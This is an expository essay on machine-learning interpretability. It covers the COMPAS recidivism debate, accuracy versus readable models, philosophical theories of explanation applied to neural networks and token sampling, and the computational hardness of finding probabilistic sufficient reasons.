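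The adjustment relied on a regression that included race as a feature and was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) repeated the regression and agreed that a model with race predicts the scores well, but they denied that this shows COMPAS depends on race.

Their first objection was that the regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Northpointe's documentation describes the relationship that way, but the data did not fit it. For people with no criminal record before the current arrest, little except age should affect the score, so the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found instead that the lowest general score fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year from then up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Black defendants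 in the data tended to be younger, so a regression that misjudges the effect of age can attribute part of it to race.

They then subtracted their estimate of the age effect and tried to predict what remained, with and without race as a feature. Their most accurate method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once they accounted for age and criminal history.

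This conclusion is also an inference from outside, and Rudin and colleagues say that only the designers could verify it. They lacked the answers to the 12 questions on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. Adding race also improved the predictions slightly in all eight of their comparisons. Neither side's analysis establishes what the formula does. ProPublica's finding that COMPAS mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants concerns results, so it would hold whatever the formula was. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model using only age is just as unfair by that standard.

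Rudin thinks people could read the COMPAS formula if Northpointe published it, so the case is stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. The secrecy directly harmed Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose parole board refused him after someone entered a wrong answer on his form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score. Such errors are likely because the form has 137 entries. If each entry independently had a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about three forms in four would contain at least one mistake.

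COMPAS's secret formula was no more accurate than a short list of rules. Angelino and colleagues tested both on 6,907 people from the same county. Their rule lists were correct for about 66.5 per cent of people and COMPAS for about 66.0 per cent, a difference of roughly 35 people. Both results are modest, because predicting "no" for everyone would be correct about 54 per cent of the time. When they made race available as a feature, none of the best lists used it. They also warn that the lists only make predictions and are not a basis for policy.

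### Accuracy and interpretability

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot fit the training data better than the best model of any kind. This is a logical reason to expect some loss of accuracy. Many people assume that readable models are less accurate in general. Rudin reproduces a chart from a US defence research agency that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, and points out that its axes have no units and that it is not based on any data.

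That advantage may disappear on new data, and the chart omits a benefit of readable models. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading its models, noticing faults in the data and correcting them. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. Her claim is strongest for structured data whose features are already meaningful. According to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a real trade-off can appear when the function to be learned is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough to support a complex model.

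### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin has a theory of why accurate readable models are so common. It uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For a chosen margin ε, the set contains every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ lowest known error + ε

Many different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so the set of accurate models may be large. If the set is also varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple models. She notes that very different algorithms tend to reach similar accuracy on the same data, which suggests that such sets are often large. Her argument is a reason to search for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, because a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. Angelino and colleagues showed that one exists for a dataset they studied by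 finding it.

The same variety weakens conclusions about the world. When Angelino and colleagues trained on different portions of their data, some of the best lists predicted a new charge for people with two or three prior offences only up to the age of 22, while others extended this to 25. A criminologist who saw only one list might look for something that changes at 23, or at 26. The lists are equally easy to read, and each shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but there is little reason to treat either age as a fact about crime. The COMPAS surrogates with and without race raise the same difficulty, because they are too close in accuracy to give much reason for preferring one explanation to the other.

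Rudin accepts that the features in a predictive model need not be causes. She sees having several equally accurate models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, though she notes that other researchers disagree. It is less welcome for people awaiting a decision, because two equally accurate models may give different predictions for the same person, and the outcome then depends on which model someone happened to choose.

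### Recent evidence on tables of data

Results from 2026 mostly support Rudin on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compared how well ten models could identify people who had had a heart attack from the health-survey answers of 442,067 Americans. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. An additive glass-box model scored 0.843, and the best of the ten, a large pretrained model for tables, scored 0.844. All ten scores were within 0.0045 of each other.

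The choice of features mattered about ten times as much. Earlier studies had reported scores near 0.89, and every model lost about 0.05 when the researchers removed two features that usually follow a heart problem (a diagnosis of angina or heart disease, and a chest scan). The study covers one task in one country and uses self-reported outcomes, but its sample is large and the researchers set their margin for a meaningful difference in advance.

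Billa and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It cannot test the trade-off directly because it includes no black boxes, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against it. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train. Additive models and searches for a short formula consistently performed best at predicting a number, but no method consistently performed best at choosing between two classes.

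According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, generally beat deep networks on tabular data, and additive models remain competitive with them, especially on small datasets. The paper describes deep networks as generally the best models in fields where data are plentiful.

Rudin's policy proposals fit this pattern because they depend on the task. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are.

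### Images and language

Lists of rules do not suit photographs, because a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin suggests imitating the way people explain a classification, by pointing to parts of the picture. She describes a network with an extra final layer of prototypes, which are parts of training images that the network has selected as typical of a class. To identify a bird, the network measures how closely parts of the new photograph resemble, for example, the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. That sum is the actual calculation behind the answer. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks their designers built them from. However, only the last step is readable, because the layers of a deep network still determine which parts count as similar.

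Whether a language model can be read directly depends largely on its task. A spam filter can be a linear model with a weight for each word, which is decomposable but has the weaknesses of any linear model with thousands of correlated features. Nobody has built a general-purpose chatbot whose whole computation a person could follow, so for now anyone who wants to understand one has to use post hoc methods, including the study of circuits.

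### Using both together

Leblanc (2023) argues in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that the two approaches complement each other. Reading a model does not answer every question about it. The lender's rule gives all five conditions equal weight, but reading it does not show how often savings change the decision. An analyst can work that out afterwards. Savings change the decision only when an applicant meets exactly two of the other four conditions, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations of those four. The share among real applicants would depend on how common each combination is.

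Reading a model also reveals little about the data behind it. Leblanc's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that produce almost the same straight line although their graphs look very different. One is a loose cloud around the line, and another is a smooth curve. Someone who sees only the formula cannot tell which dataset produced it, and needs further analysis to find out whether a straight line was a sensible choice.

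A readable model can be used to check explanations. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for calculating attribution scores, on their glass-box model. Unlike a black box, it let them calculate exactly which features were most important. SHAP's ranking came closer to the exact one as they gave it more samples. LIME's did not, and only about six of its top ten features were in the exact top ten. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of importance.

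Leblanc also expects explanations of simple models to be more accurate, because there is less to leave out. He still agrees with Rudin that all explanations are wrong, but that claim is too strong for a case like the 6 combinations out of 16. His position paper has no new experiments, and he asks others to test the benefits. The benefits also vary between models, because an analyst can check an explanation against a readable model only where one exists, and there are none for the largest networks.

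## What it means for an explanation to be probable

Most explanations of large networks come from analysis after training, and careful analysts call them probable. This can mean that the explanation is about chances, as when a doctor says that smoking makes lung cancer more likely, or that the analyst is unsure whether the explanation is right, as when a doctor says that a rash is probably an allergy. Philosophers of science worked on both kinds of uncertainty decades before anyone applied their ideas to neural networks.

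### Hempel's two models of explanation

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that explaining an event means showing why people could have expected it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set out the first of his two models, deductive-nomological explanation ("nomological" roughly means lawful). It is an argument of this form:

- general laws: L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
- particular facts: C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
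- therefore: E, the event

The laws and facts together are the explanans, the part that explains, and E is the explanandum. In one of their examples, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The facts are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when heated, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube warms and widens first, which lowers the mercury, and that the mercury then expands and rises.

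Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The event must follow logically from the explanans (the laws and facts that explain it), the derivation must need the laws, the explanans must be testable by experiment or observation, and the explanans must be true. The explanation of the loan applicant's approval seems to meet these requirements. Its law is that the lender's model approves everyone who meets at least three of the five conditions. She meets all five, so her approval follows.

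Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, added a second model for laws that state only probabilities. An inductive-statistical explanation has this form:

- statistical law: the probability that an F is G is r
- particular fact: this case is F
- therefore, with strength r: this case is G

Hempel's example is a patient, John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection. The premises are that Jones took penicillin and that almost everyone with such an infection who takes penicillin recovers quickly. The number r measures how strongly these premises support the conclusion that Jones recovers quickly, and Hempel required r to be high.

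New information can overturn a statistical argument even when all its premises are true. The lender's model approves 7 of the 8 possible kinds of applicant who have a regular income and low debts, so if all kinds are equally common, those two facts make approval highly probable. But suppose one such applicant also has missed payments, no savings and a new address. The model refuses everyone with this combination of features, so a second argument, also with true premises, leads to the opposite conclusion. Hempel therefore required an inductive explanation to take account of all the relevant evidence. A valid deduction needs no such rule, because further true premises cannot overturn it.

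### Improbable events and relevant facts

The requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable excludes explanations that doctors accept. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. A doctor who attributes a patient's paresis to untreated syphilis seems to have explained it, yet anyone who knew only about the syphilis would have expected the patient not to develop the disease.

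Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, argues that an explanation must cite relevant facts, meaning facts that change the event's probability, but need not make the event probable. On this view, untreated syphilis can help explain paresis because it makes paresis much more likely than it is in the general population, even though the probability remains low.

Syphilis may be only part of the explanation, since some undiscovered factor may determine which patients develop paresis. Salmon accepts this possibility in medicine but thinks that in some of physics there is no such hidden factor. Suppose an alloy contains uranium-238, which is radioactive, and lead, which is stable, and a single atom in it decays during one minute. The explanation is that it was a uranium atom, and that such atoms have a small chance of decaying in any given minute. According to current physics, nothing further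 distinguishes that atom from the uranium atoms that did not decay.

In Salmon's full account, an explanation has three parts: the probability of the outcome in some broad class, a division of that class into groups with different probabilities, and the group to which the case belongs. Each group must be homogeneous, which means that no other relevant fact would divide it further. In the loan model, the broad class is all 32 combinations of answers, of which the model approves 16. Income is relevant because the model approves 11 of the 16 combinations with a regular income and 5 of the 16 without one. But neither group is homogeneous, since the other four conditions also matter. Dividing the class by the number of conditions met gives homogeneous groups, because the model approves either all or none of the combinations in each.

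Relevant facts can also lower the probability of the event they explain. Salmon imagines a game with two biased pennies, each used half the time. One lands heads on 90 per cent of tosses and the other on 10 per cent. If the second penny lands heads, citing that penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. Salmon still counts this as an explanation. Many people disagree, but the alternative is to say that improbable events have no explanation.

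The test of relevance also excludes bad explanations that Hempel's models allow. In Salmon's example, John Jones takes his wife's birth control pills, no man who takes such pills becomes pregnant, and therefore Jones does not become pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but the pills don't explain why he does not become pregnant. Someone could also deduce the loan approval from a regular income, low debts, some savings and a surname beginning with M. An irrelevant premise leaves the deduction valid, but it could mislead an applicant trying to work out what the lender cares about.

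A fact can stop being relevant once another fact is known. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but once we know that the air pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading adds nothing. Salmon says that the pressure "screens off" the reading. Age may work the same way for the lender, because once an analyst knows an applicant's answers on the five conditions, knowing the applicant's age doesn't help predict the model's decision.

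Relevance is still not causation, because different causal structures can produce the same pattern of relevance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the pattern is the same whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation by statistics alone. Hempel's models have a related problem, because a deduction can run from effect to cause. People can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. Likewise, anyone who knows that the lender approved a man with high debts and missed payments can deduce that he has savings, but the approval does not explain why he has them. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) surveyed the main theories and collections of written explanations,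 and concluded that an explanation must cite the causes or mechanisms responsible for the event.

### A word with a 3 per cent chance

Language models produce improbable events all the time. Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "For breakfast she had". It calculates a chance of 40 per cent for "toast", 25 per cent for "eggs" and 3 per cent for "kippers", and divides the rest among other words. The software then draws a word at random and gets "kippers". (For simplicity, each word here is a single token.)

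Hempel's inductive-statistical model requires an explanation to make the result highly probable. The prompt and the weights do not explain this result under that model, because they made "kippers" improbable. They would not explain "toast" either, because its probability was only 40 per cent, even though it was the most probable word.

Salmon's account can explain "kippers" much as it explains paresis. If the model's average chance of producing that word across all kinds of text is one in 100,000, this prompt made it 3,000 times more likely. However, the same facts would have explained "toast" equally well if the model had drawn that word instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon accepts this consequence but acknowledges that many people find it odd. Nothing in the prompt or the weights explains why the word was "kippers" rather than "toast".

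The draw itself may explain that. Software usually gets its random numbers from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. Suppose the program assigns "toast" the numbers from 0 to 0.40, "eggs" those from 0.40 to 0.65, and "kippers" those from 0.65 to 0.68. If the formula produces 0.66, the program picks "kippers". Anyone who recorded the seed can deduce that word, so a deductive explanation exists.

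In Salmon's terms, the model's runs on this prompt are not homogeneous, because the seed separates runs that must produce "kippers" from runs that cannot. If nobody recorded the seed, the runs are homogeneous only as far as anyone knows, like the patients with untreated syphilis. The case would be like that of the uranium atom only if the number came from a random physical process.

An explanation that cites the seed is correct but rarely useful, because a draw of 0.66 would have selected any word in that position. People who ask about "kippers" usually want to know why the model gave it any probability at all. The encyclopedia describes an alternative view that suits this question better, in which statistical theories explain the probabilities of outcomes rather than the individual outcomes. On this view, what needs explaining is the 3 per cent probability, which follows exactly from the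 weights and the prompt.

Long texts often contain improbable words. If a model has a 3 per cent chance of choosing an improbable word at each of 100 points, whatever it chose before, about 95 per cent of the texts it writes will contain at least one. Salmon accepts that calculations like this explain why improbable events happen from time to time, but not why a particular one happened when it did.

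### Whether a network can be too complex to explain

Deriving the 3 per cent from the weights takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that such a derivation is still an explanation. Their indefeasibility thesis holds that adding complexity to the explanation of something does not make that thing less explainable.

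They defend the thesis for several theories of explanation, including both of Hempel's. If an event follows from a law, it also follows from a longer list of laws that together imply the first one. For instance, the attraction of iron to magnets explains why a steel ball rolls towards a magnet. Replacing that law with detailed equations for magnetic force, friction and motion would make the explanation harder to understand, but the event would still follow from laws and facts. In a statistical explanation, further relevant facts may raise or lower the event's probability, but the form of the argument stays the same.

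The main example is a network that classifies mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. A deductive explanation of one classification would list every weight and connection in the network, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable class. Its conclusion would be the class the network chose.

They also offer a statistical explanation of the network's accuracy. In tests, the network's classifications matched expert assessments on four categories of density 77 per cent of the time. In the explanation, details of the training process would serve as statistical laws and the 41,479 training images as facts, and from these one would infer how often the network is likely to be right.

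On this view, complexity reduces understanding. To understand something, people must have an explanation of it and grasp that explanation, and whether they can grasp it depends partly on who they are. An engineer may understand a description of the network that means nothing to a radiologist. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that accuracy may trade off against understandability but not against explainability.

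They concede that readers may object to their thesis because it counts many unsatisfying accounts as explanations. Other philosophers do object. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative", and point out that computer scientists would not work so hard on explainability if every network already had it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, says that the entire history of an output, including the model, its training and its data, is not an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. The disagreement is partly about the word "explanation", since both sides accept that this history exists and that people cannot understand it.

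### Turning one explanation into another

If every network already has an explanation, interpretability research must do something other than supply one. Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as starting with one explanation and producing another that is easier to understand. Interpretability in their sense is the possibility of doing this, and does not require the model itself to be readable. They classify interpretations in three ways.

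An interpretation is partial if the new explanation has the same explanandum as the old one. For example, an analyst might explain the same lending decision by replacing the lender's program that searches ten trios of conditions with the rule "approve anyone who meets at least three". A partial interpretation can also keep the premises and conclusion but connect them with a shorter proof. In a total interpretation, the explanandum changes too. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation whose conclusion is that an unexplained variable *v* is relevant to a tissue classification. An investigator discovers that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan, and rewrites every part of the explanation accordingly. A total interpretation needs a further reason to think that understanding the new explanation will help people understand the original one.

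An explanation is local relative to a more global one if it covers only some of the cases the other covers. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. If only positive inputs are considered, the explanation can be that the output equals the input. For applicants with a regular income and low debts, the lender's rule reduces to "approve anyone who meets at least one of the other three conditions". This local rule covers 8 of the 32 combinations and is right about all of them. The most local explanation covers a single decision.

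An approximative interpretation replaces the original function *f* with a function *g* that is easier to understand and gives similar outputs. Erasmus and colleagues suggest measuring the difference by summing (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² over the inputs. The lender's surrogate, which is correct for 26 of the 32 combinations, is approximative. An isomorphic interpretation matches the original exactly but presents it in a more familiar form.

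Making an approximation more accurate can make it too complex to understand. A decision tree can imitate a neural network to any desired accuracy, but the trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Even an exact equivalent may not be understandable, just as a person may understand a sentence in English but not its Hungarian translation.

Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a tree which matches a network's outputs to any desired accuracy is close to an isomorphic interpretation of the network. They therefore seem to require only behavioural faithfulness of an isomorphic interpretation. By that standard, the rule that counts conditions is an isomorphic interpretation of the program that searches trios.

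### Páez's reply

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output then has one. Erasmus and colleagues also reject that reading as irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI. They mean an explanation that someone can state. Páez argues that the thesis is false in this sense, because a scientific explanation must be true and its laws must be general, and nobody can state one that meets these requirements for a deep network.

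Páez argues that a true description of a deep network exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects", for two reasons. Nobody has direct access to the network's hidden layers, so nobody can verify its weights. Many different settings of the weights can also fit the data equally well, so nobody can establish which of them produced a given output.

Anyone who downloads an open model can read every weight and repeat the run exactly, so the argument is wrong about open models. Its second step relies on the fact that examples of a network's inputs and outputs do not fully determine its weights. For example, if two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but the outputs do not. The examples therefore cannot show which arrangement the network has, but someone with the model file can check.

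The premise is much more plausible for people without such access. A defendant with a COMPAS score cannot check the formula, and a customer who uses a chatbot through a website cannot read its weights, because in each case a company has chosen to keep the model closed.

A single trained model, run under fixed conditions, gives the same prediction each time it receives the same inputs. Páez says that a bank which trains an accurate model on features such as income, age and credit history has no guarantee of this. The predictions could well differ if the bank trained the model again, but Páez himself says later in the chapter that a trained model does not behave stochastically (at random).

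His objection about generality is harder to answer. Hempel said that a law cannot be a summary of a finite number of particular facts, and a list of weights looks like such a summary. One possible reply is to treat the weights as particular facts instead of laws. The general statements would then be the rules of arithmetic and the principle that a working computer carries out its program, and the particular facts would be that this computer ran this program with these weights on this input. The output would still follow from the general statements and the facts together.

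Another reply is that the requirement for a law is doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no account of what makes something a law has won general acceptance. Biologists explain inheritance with Mendel's law of segregation, which has exceptions. Some philosophers have concluded that explanations do not need laws.

Páez is more persuasive about the statistical explanation of the mammogram network. Hempel's inductive-statistical model was meant to explain individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain an accuracy rate. They do not say how details of training could serve as statistical laws. If the law is only that the network is usually right, it gives no information about how the network reached a particular answer.

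The two sides are closer on the practical question. Páez recommends giving up the word "explanation" and aiming for understanding, which he judges by what people can do with their knowledge. Someone who understands the lender's model can correctly predict what would happen if an applicant spent her savings. A surrogate could help them make that prediction even if it were only "true enough". Erasmus and colleagues also see the problem as one of understanding.

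People disagree about whether the full record of a model's computation is an explanation, but the record is equally reliable either way. Uncertainty arises when someone replaces it with a statement that people can read.

### Two meanings of "probably"

A readable statement can be uncertain in either of the two senses. Hempel came close to this distinction when he reconsidered his requirement that an explanation be true. In 1948, he and Oppenheim had rejected the weaker requirement that an explanation only be strongly supported by evidence. Under that requirement, a well-supported explanation that later evidence refuted would have been correct at first and then stopped being correct. It is more natural to say that it was never correct, although it had once seemed probable.

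By 1962, Hempel thought both ideas were useful. A true explanation has a true explanans, whether or not anyone knows it is true. A potential explanation has the right form but may be false, and evidence can support it to varying degrees. He suggested that where this support can be measured, the probability of a deductive explanation is the probability that its explanans is true, given the evidence. This probability is a credence, the degree of belief that the evidence justifies.

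A probability stated inside an explanation is different from the probability that the explanation is true. Someone who has run the model can be practically certain that "The word had a 3 per cent chance" is true, even though it is a statement about chance. "The lender's program counts the yes answers" does not mention chance, but someone who has seen only the program's decisions may have little reason to believe it. The loan model provides examples of explanations that do and do not mention chance, with strong and weak reasons to believe each kind.

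| | Fully checked | Limited evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **No chance in the statement** | "The model approves everyone who meets at least three conditions", read from the rule | "The program counts the yes answers", guessed from its decisions |
| **Chance in the statement** | "The model approves 7 of the 8 kinds of applicant with an income and low debts", counted from the full list | "The model approves about nine in ten applicants with an income and low debts", estimated from past decisions |

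People often leave it unclear which kind of uncertainty they mean. "She was probably approved because of her income and low debts" might mean that those two facts usually lead to approval, or that the speaker suspects they were the reason. More evidence can raise or lower the speaker's credence that they were the reason. But if the two facts lead to approval in 7 out of 8 cases, more evidence won't make it 8 out of 8. The reason itself would have to change, for instance by adding a year without missed payments.

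### Four sources of doubt

Even someone with full access to a model can have four kinds of doubt about a readable explanation of it.

A reason may have limited coverage, meaning it holds for most matching inputs but not all. For example, a regular income and low debts lead to approval for only 7 of the 8 possible kinds of applicant who have both.

A number in an explanation may have estimation error because the analyst calculated it from a sample of runs. Savings change the lender's decision in 37.5 per cent of the combinations of the other four conditions, but an analyst who tested only ten randomly drawn combinations could easily report 20 or 50 per cent.

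Rival accounts of what happens inside the model may fit the same decisions. Someone who sees only the lender's decisions cannot tell whether its program counts conditions or searches trios of them, no matter how many decisions they see.

Finally, a short explanation may mislead by leaving out relevant facts. "You were approved because you have a regular income, low debts and no missed payments" is true of the applicant who meets all five conditions. But it omits her savings and settled address, so she may wrongly conclude that the model would have refused her without a regular income.

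## Reasons that hold for most inputs but not all

The lender's model approves most but not all applicants with a regular income and low debts. Computer scientists have defined reasons of this kind precisely and worked out how hard it is to find short ones.

### Exact and probabilistic reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the model's output whatever the other features are. Some authors call it an abductive explanation or a prime implicant. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the usual definition. For a model *f* and an input *x*, a set of features *S* is a sufficient reason if

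*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *z* that has the same values as *x* on *S*

For the applicant who meets all five of the lender's conditions, any three of them form a sufficient reason, but no two do. The full description of an input is always a sufficient reason for its output, so researchers look for small sets of facts. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any part of it would break the guarantee. It is a smallest reason if no other sufficient reason has fewer facts.

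A minimal reason is not always the smallest one. Suppose another lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who has both a regular income and low debts. For an applicant with all three, the income and low debts form a minimal reason, but the guarantor alone is a smaller one.

The probabilistic version, which Subercaseaux and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Wäldchen and colleagues, replaces "every" with "most". Someone chooses a threshold δ between 0 and 1, and *S* is a δ-sufficient reason if

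Pr( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* has the same values as *x* on *S* ) ≥ δ

where *z* is a random input. The probability on the left is the reason's coverage probability. A threshold of 1 brings back the exact definition, as long as every input has some chance of being drawn.

In the loan example, suppose an applicant is equally likely to meet or fail each condition not included in the reason. A regular income and low debts then have a coverage probability of 7/8, because the model refuses only someone who fails all three of the other conditions. A regular income alone has a coverage probability of 11/16. The lender could give two facts as its reason if the threshold were 0.85, but would need three if it were 0.95.

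### Which inputs to count

These figures are based on the assumption that applicants meet each open condition half the time, but real applicants may meet some conditions more or less often. The table gives the coverage probability under three assumptions about how often they meet each one.

| Reason given | Open conditions met 20% of the time | Met 50% of the time | Met 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
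| Nothing | 0.058 | 0.5 | 0.942 |
| One condition met | 0.181 | 0.688 | 0.973 |
| Two conditions met | 0.488 | 0.875 | 0.992 |
| Three conditions met | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model is the same for all three populations, but among applicants who rarely meet the other conditions, an income and low debts lead to refusal slightly more often than approval. The coverage probability therefore depends on both the model and the population, and it means little unless the population is stated. Only the exact reason in the bottom row holds for all three populations.

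The last column need not describe any real group of applicants. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use a distribution that favours inputs similar to the one being explained. An input that differs from it in *k* features gets a weight proportional to e^(−σ*k*), where the user chooses σ. Setting σ to 0 gives every input the same weight, which produces the middle column for the lender. At about 1.39, each open feature keeps the applicant's own value 80 per cent of the time, which produces the last column for someone who meets all five conditions. There are good reasons to study a model's behaviour near one applicant, but a company could also use this setting to make a weak reason look strong.

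Features can also be linked. If everyone with low debts also had savings, applicants with an income and low debts would always be approved in practice, although the rule alone does not guarantee it.

### When an extra fact lowers the probability

Further facts can weaken a probabilistic reason, just as they can overturn one of Hempel's statistical arguments. They never weaken an exact one.

Suppose a model refuses only applicants who have a past default and no guarantor, and that the four combinations of default and guarantor status are equally likely. Our applicant has both a default and a guarantor, so the model approves him. With nothing fixed, the probability of approval is 0.75, since the model refuses one of the four combinations. Fixing the default lowers it to 0.5, because the decision then depends only on the guarantor. Fixing the guarantor as well raises it to 1.

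The probability falls because the default counts against him. A sensible explanation would leave it out, since the guarantor alone ensures approval. But in some models, the drop can't be traced to a single fact. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three yes-or-no features. Its figures imply that the tree outputs no only when exactly two of the features are present, so an input with all three gets a yes. For that input, the full set of facts has a coverage probability of 1, any set of one or two facts has 0.5, and the empty set has 0.625.

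The obvious way to search for a short reason is to start with all the facts and remove them one at a time, as long as the probability still meets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.625, this method stops immediately on this tree, because removing any one fact lowers the probability to 0.5. It returns all three facts, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

### Why exact reasons tend to be long

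An exact reason has to rule out every exception, including very unlikely ones. Subercaseaux and colleagues show how long this can make a reason, using a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, the other 999 have a weight of 1 each, and the model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, an exact reason must include the first feature, because the others can't reach 1,250 without it. It must also include 250 of the others, in case all the rest are absent, for a total of 251 facts.

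Yet the first feature alone has a coverage probability above 0.999999 if each of the other 999 is present half the time, because about 500 of them will be present and almost never fewer than 250. Requiring certainty makes the reason 251 times as long in order to exclude an event with a probability below one in a million. Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that a slight change in the threshold can sometimes greatly change the size of the smallest reason.

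In a more familiar example from Koriche and colleagues, an exact reason for approving a loan lists six facts, including citizenship, the age of the account and time in employment. A shorter reason lists only two, a sufficient income and a low ratio of debt to income, but it fails for 2 per cent of the applicants who match it. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can reason about only four or five interacting variables, so six facts may already be too many, and 251 certainly are.

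### How hard reasons are to find

A model with 100 features has about 17 trillion possible sets of ten facts. Checking just one of them by trying every matching input would take more than 10²⁷ runs of the model. Better methods avoid most of this work for some types of model, and complexity theory helps show where such methods cannot exist. Many of the results are proofs that a problem is NP-hard, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In polynomial time, the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

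Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise the early results on how hard these reasons are to find. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest exact reason takes polynomial time for linear models, is NP-hard for decision trees and is harder still for neural networks. Networks are harder because the analyst has to search for a set of facts and, for each candidate set, search again for an input that breaks the guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues showed in 2021 that probabilistic reasons for networks belong to a class that theorists believe is even harder, because the analyst has to know how many exceptions there are, not just whether one exists. Unless P = NP, their results also rule out any efficient method that always finds a set reasonably close to the smallest size.

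Arenas and colleagues showed that, for any fixed threshold, finding a smallest probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which many people regard as easy to interpret. Minimality is a weaker requirement, and for exact reasons, removing one fact at a time finds a minimal reason quickly. But when the user can choose a threshold below 1, finding even a minimal reason for a tree is NP-hard. The three-feature tree shows why removing one fact at a time fails. The method still works for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from no to yes can never turn an approval into a refusal. The lender's five-condition rule has the same property.

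These results concern the worst cases, and typical cases may be much easier. Arenas and colleagues translate the search into a logic problem for a SAT solver, a program that is often fast on problems that are hard in theory, and report that it can handle practical trees. Another option is to settle for a reason from which no single fact can be removed, even if removing several at once might work. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that such a reason can be found in polynomial time for decision trees. According to *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), 99.8 per cent of the reasons computed this way for trees in earlier experiments were minimal in the full sense. Trees like the three-feature example therefore seem to be rare in practice.

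Subercaseaux and colleagues found a way around the difficulty for linear models. Calculating even one coverage probability exactly is intractable for these models, but estimating it from random inputs is easy. Their method scores each feature by the size of its weight, with a plus sign if the feature's value supports the decision and a minus sign if it counts against it. It then fixes features in order of score, highest first, until the estimated probability is high enough. In one example, a model has weights of 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and outputs yes if the weights of the features present add up to at least 5. The input has the first, fourth and fifth features. The coverage probability is 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 after fixing the presence of the first feature, 7/8 after also fixing the absence of the third, and 1 after also fixing the presence of the fourth. Fixing any pair other than the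 first and third gives a probability of at most 5/8.

The method draws its threshold at random from a narrow range around the one requested. This makes the threshold slightly imprecise, but also unlikely to land on a value that is hard to distinguish from the true probability. The running time is polynomial but can still be long. Subercaseaux and colleagues say that 500 features, a range of 0.1 either side of the requested threshold and a 1 per cent chance of failure already require a lot of computation. By their formula, each step would need more than 100 million random inputs.

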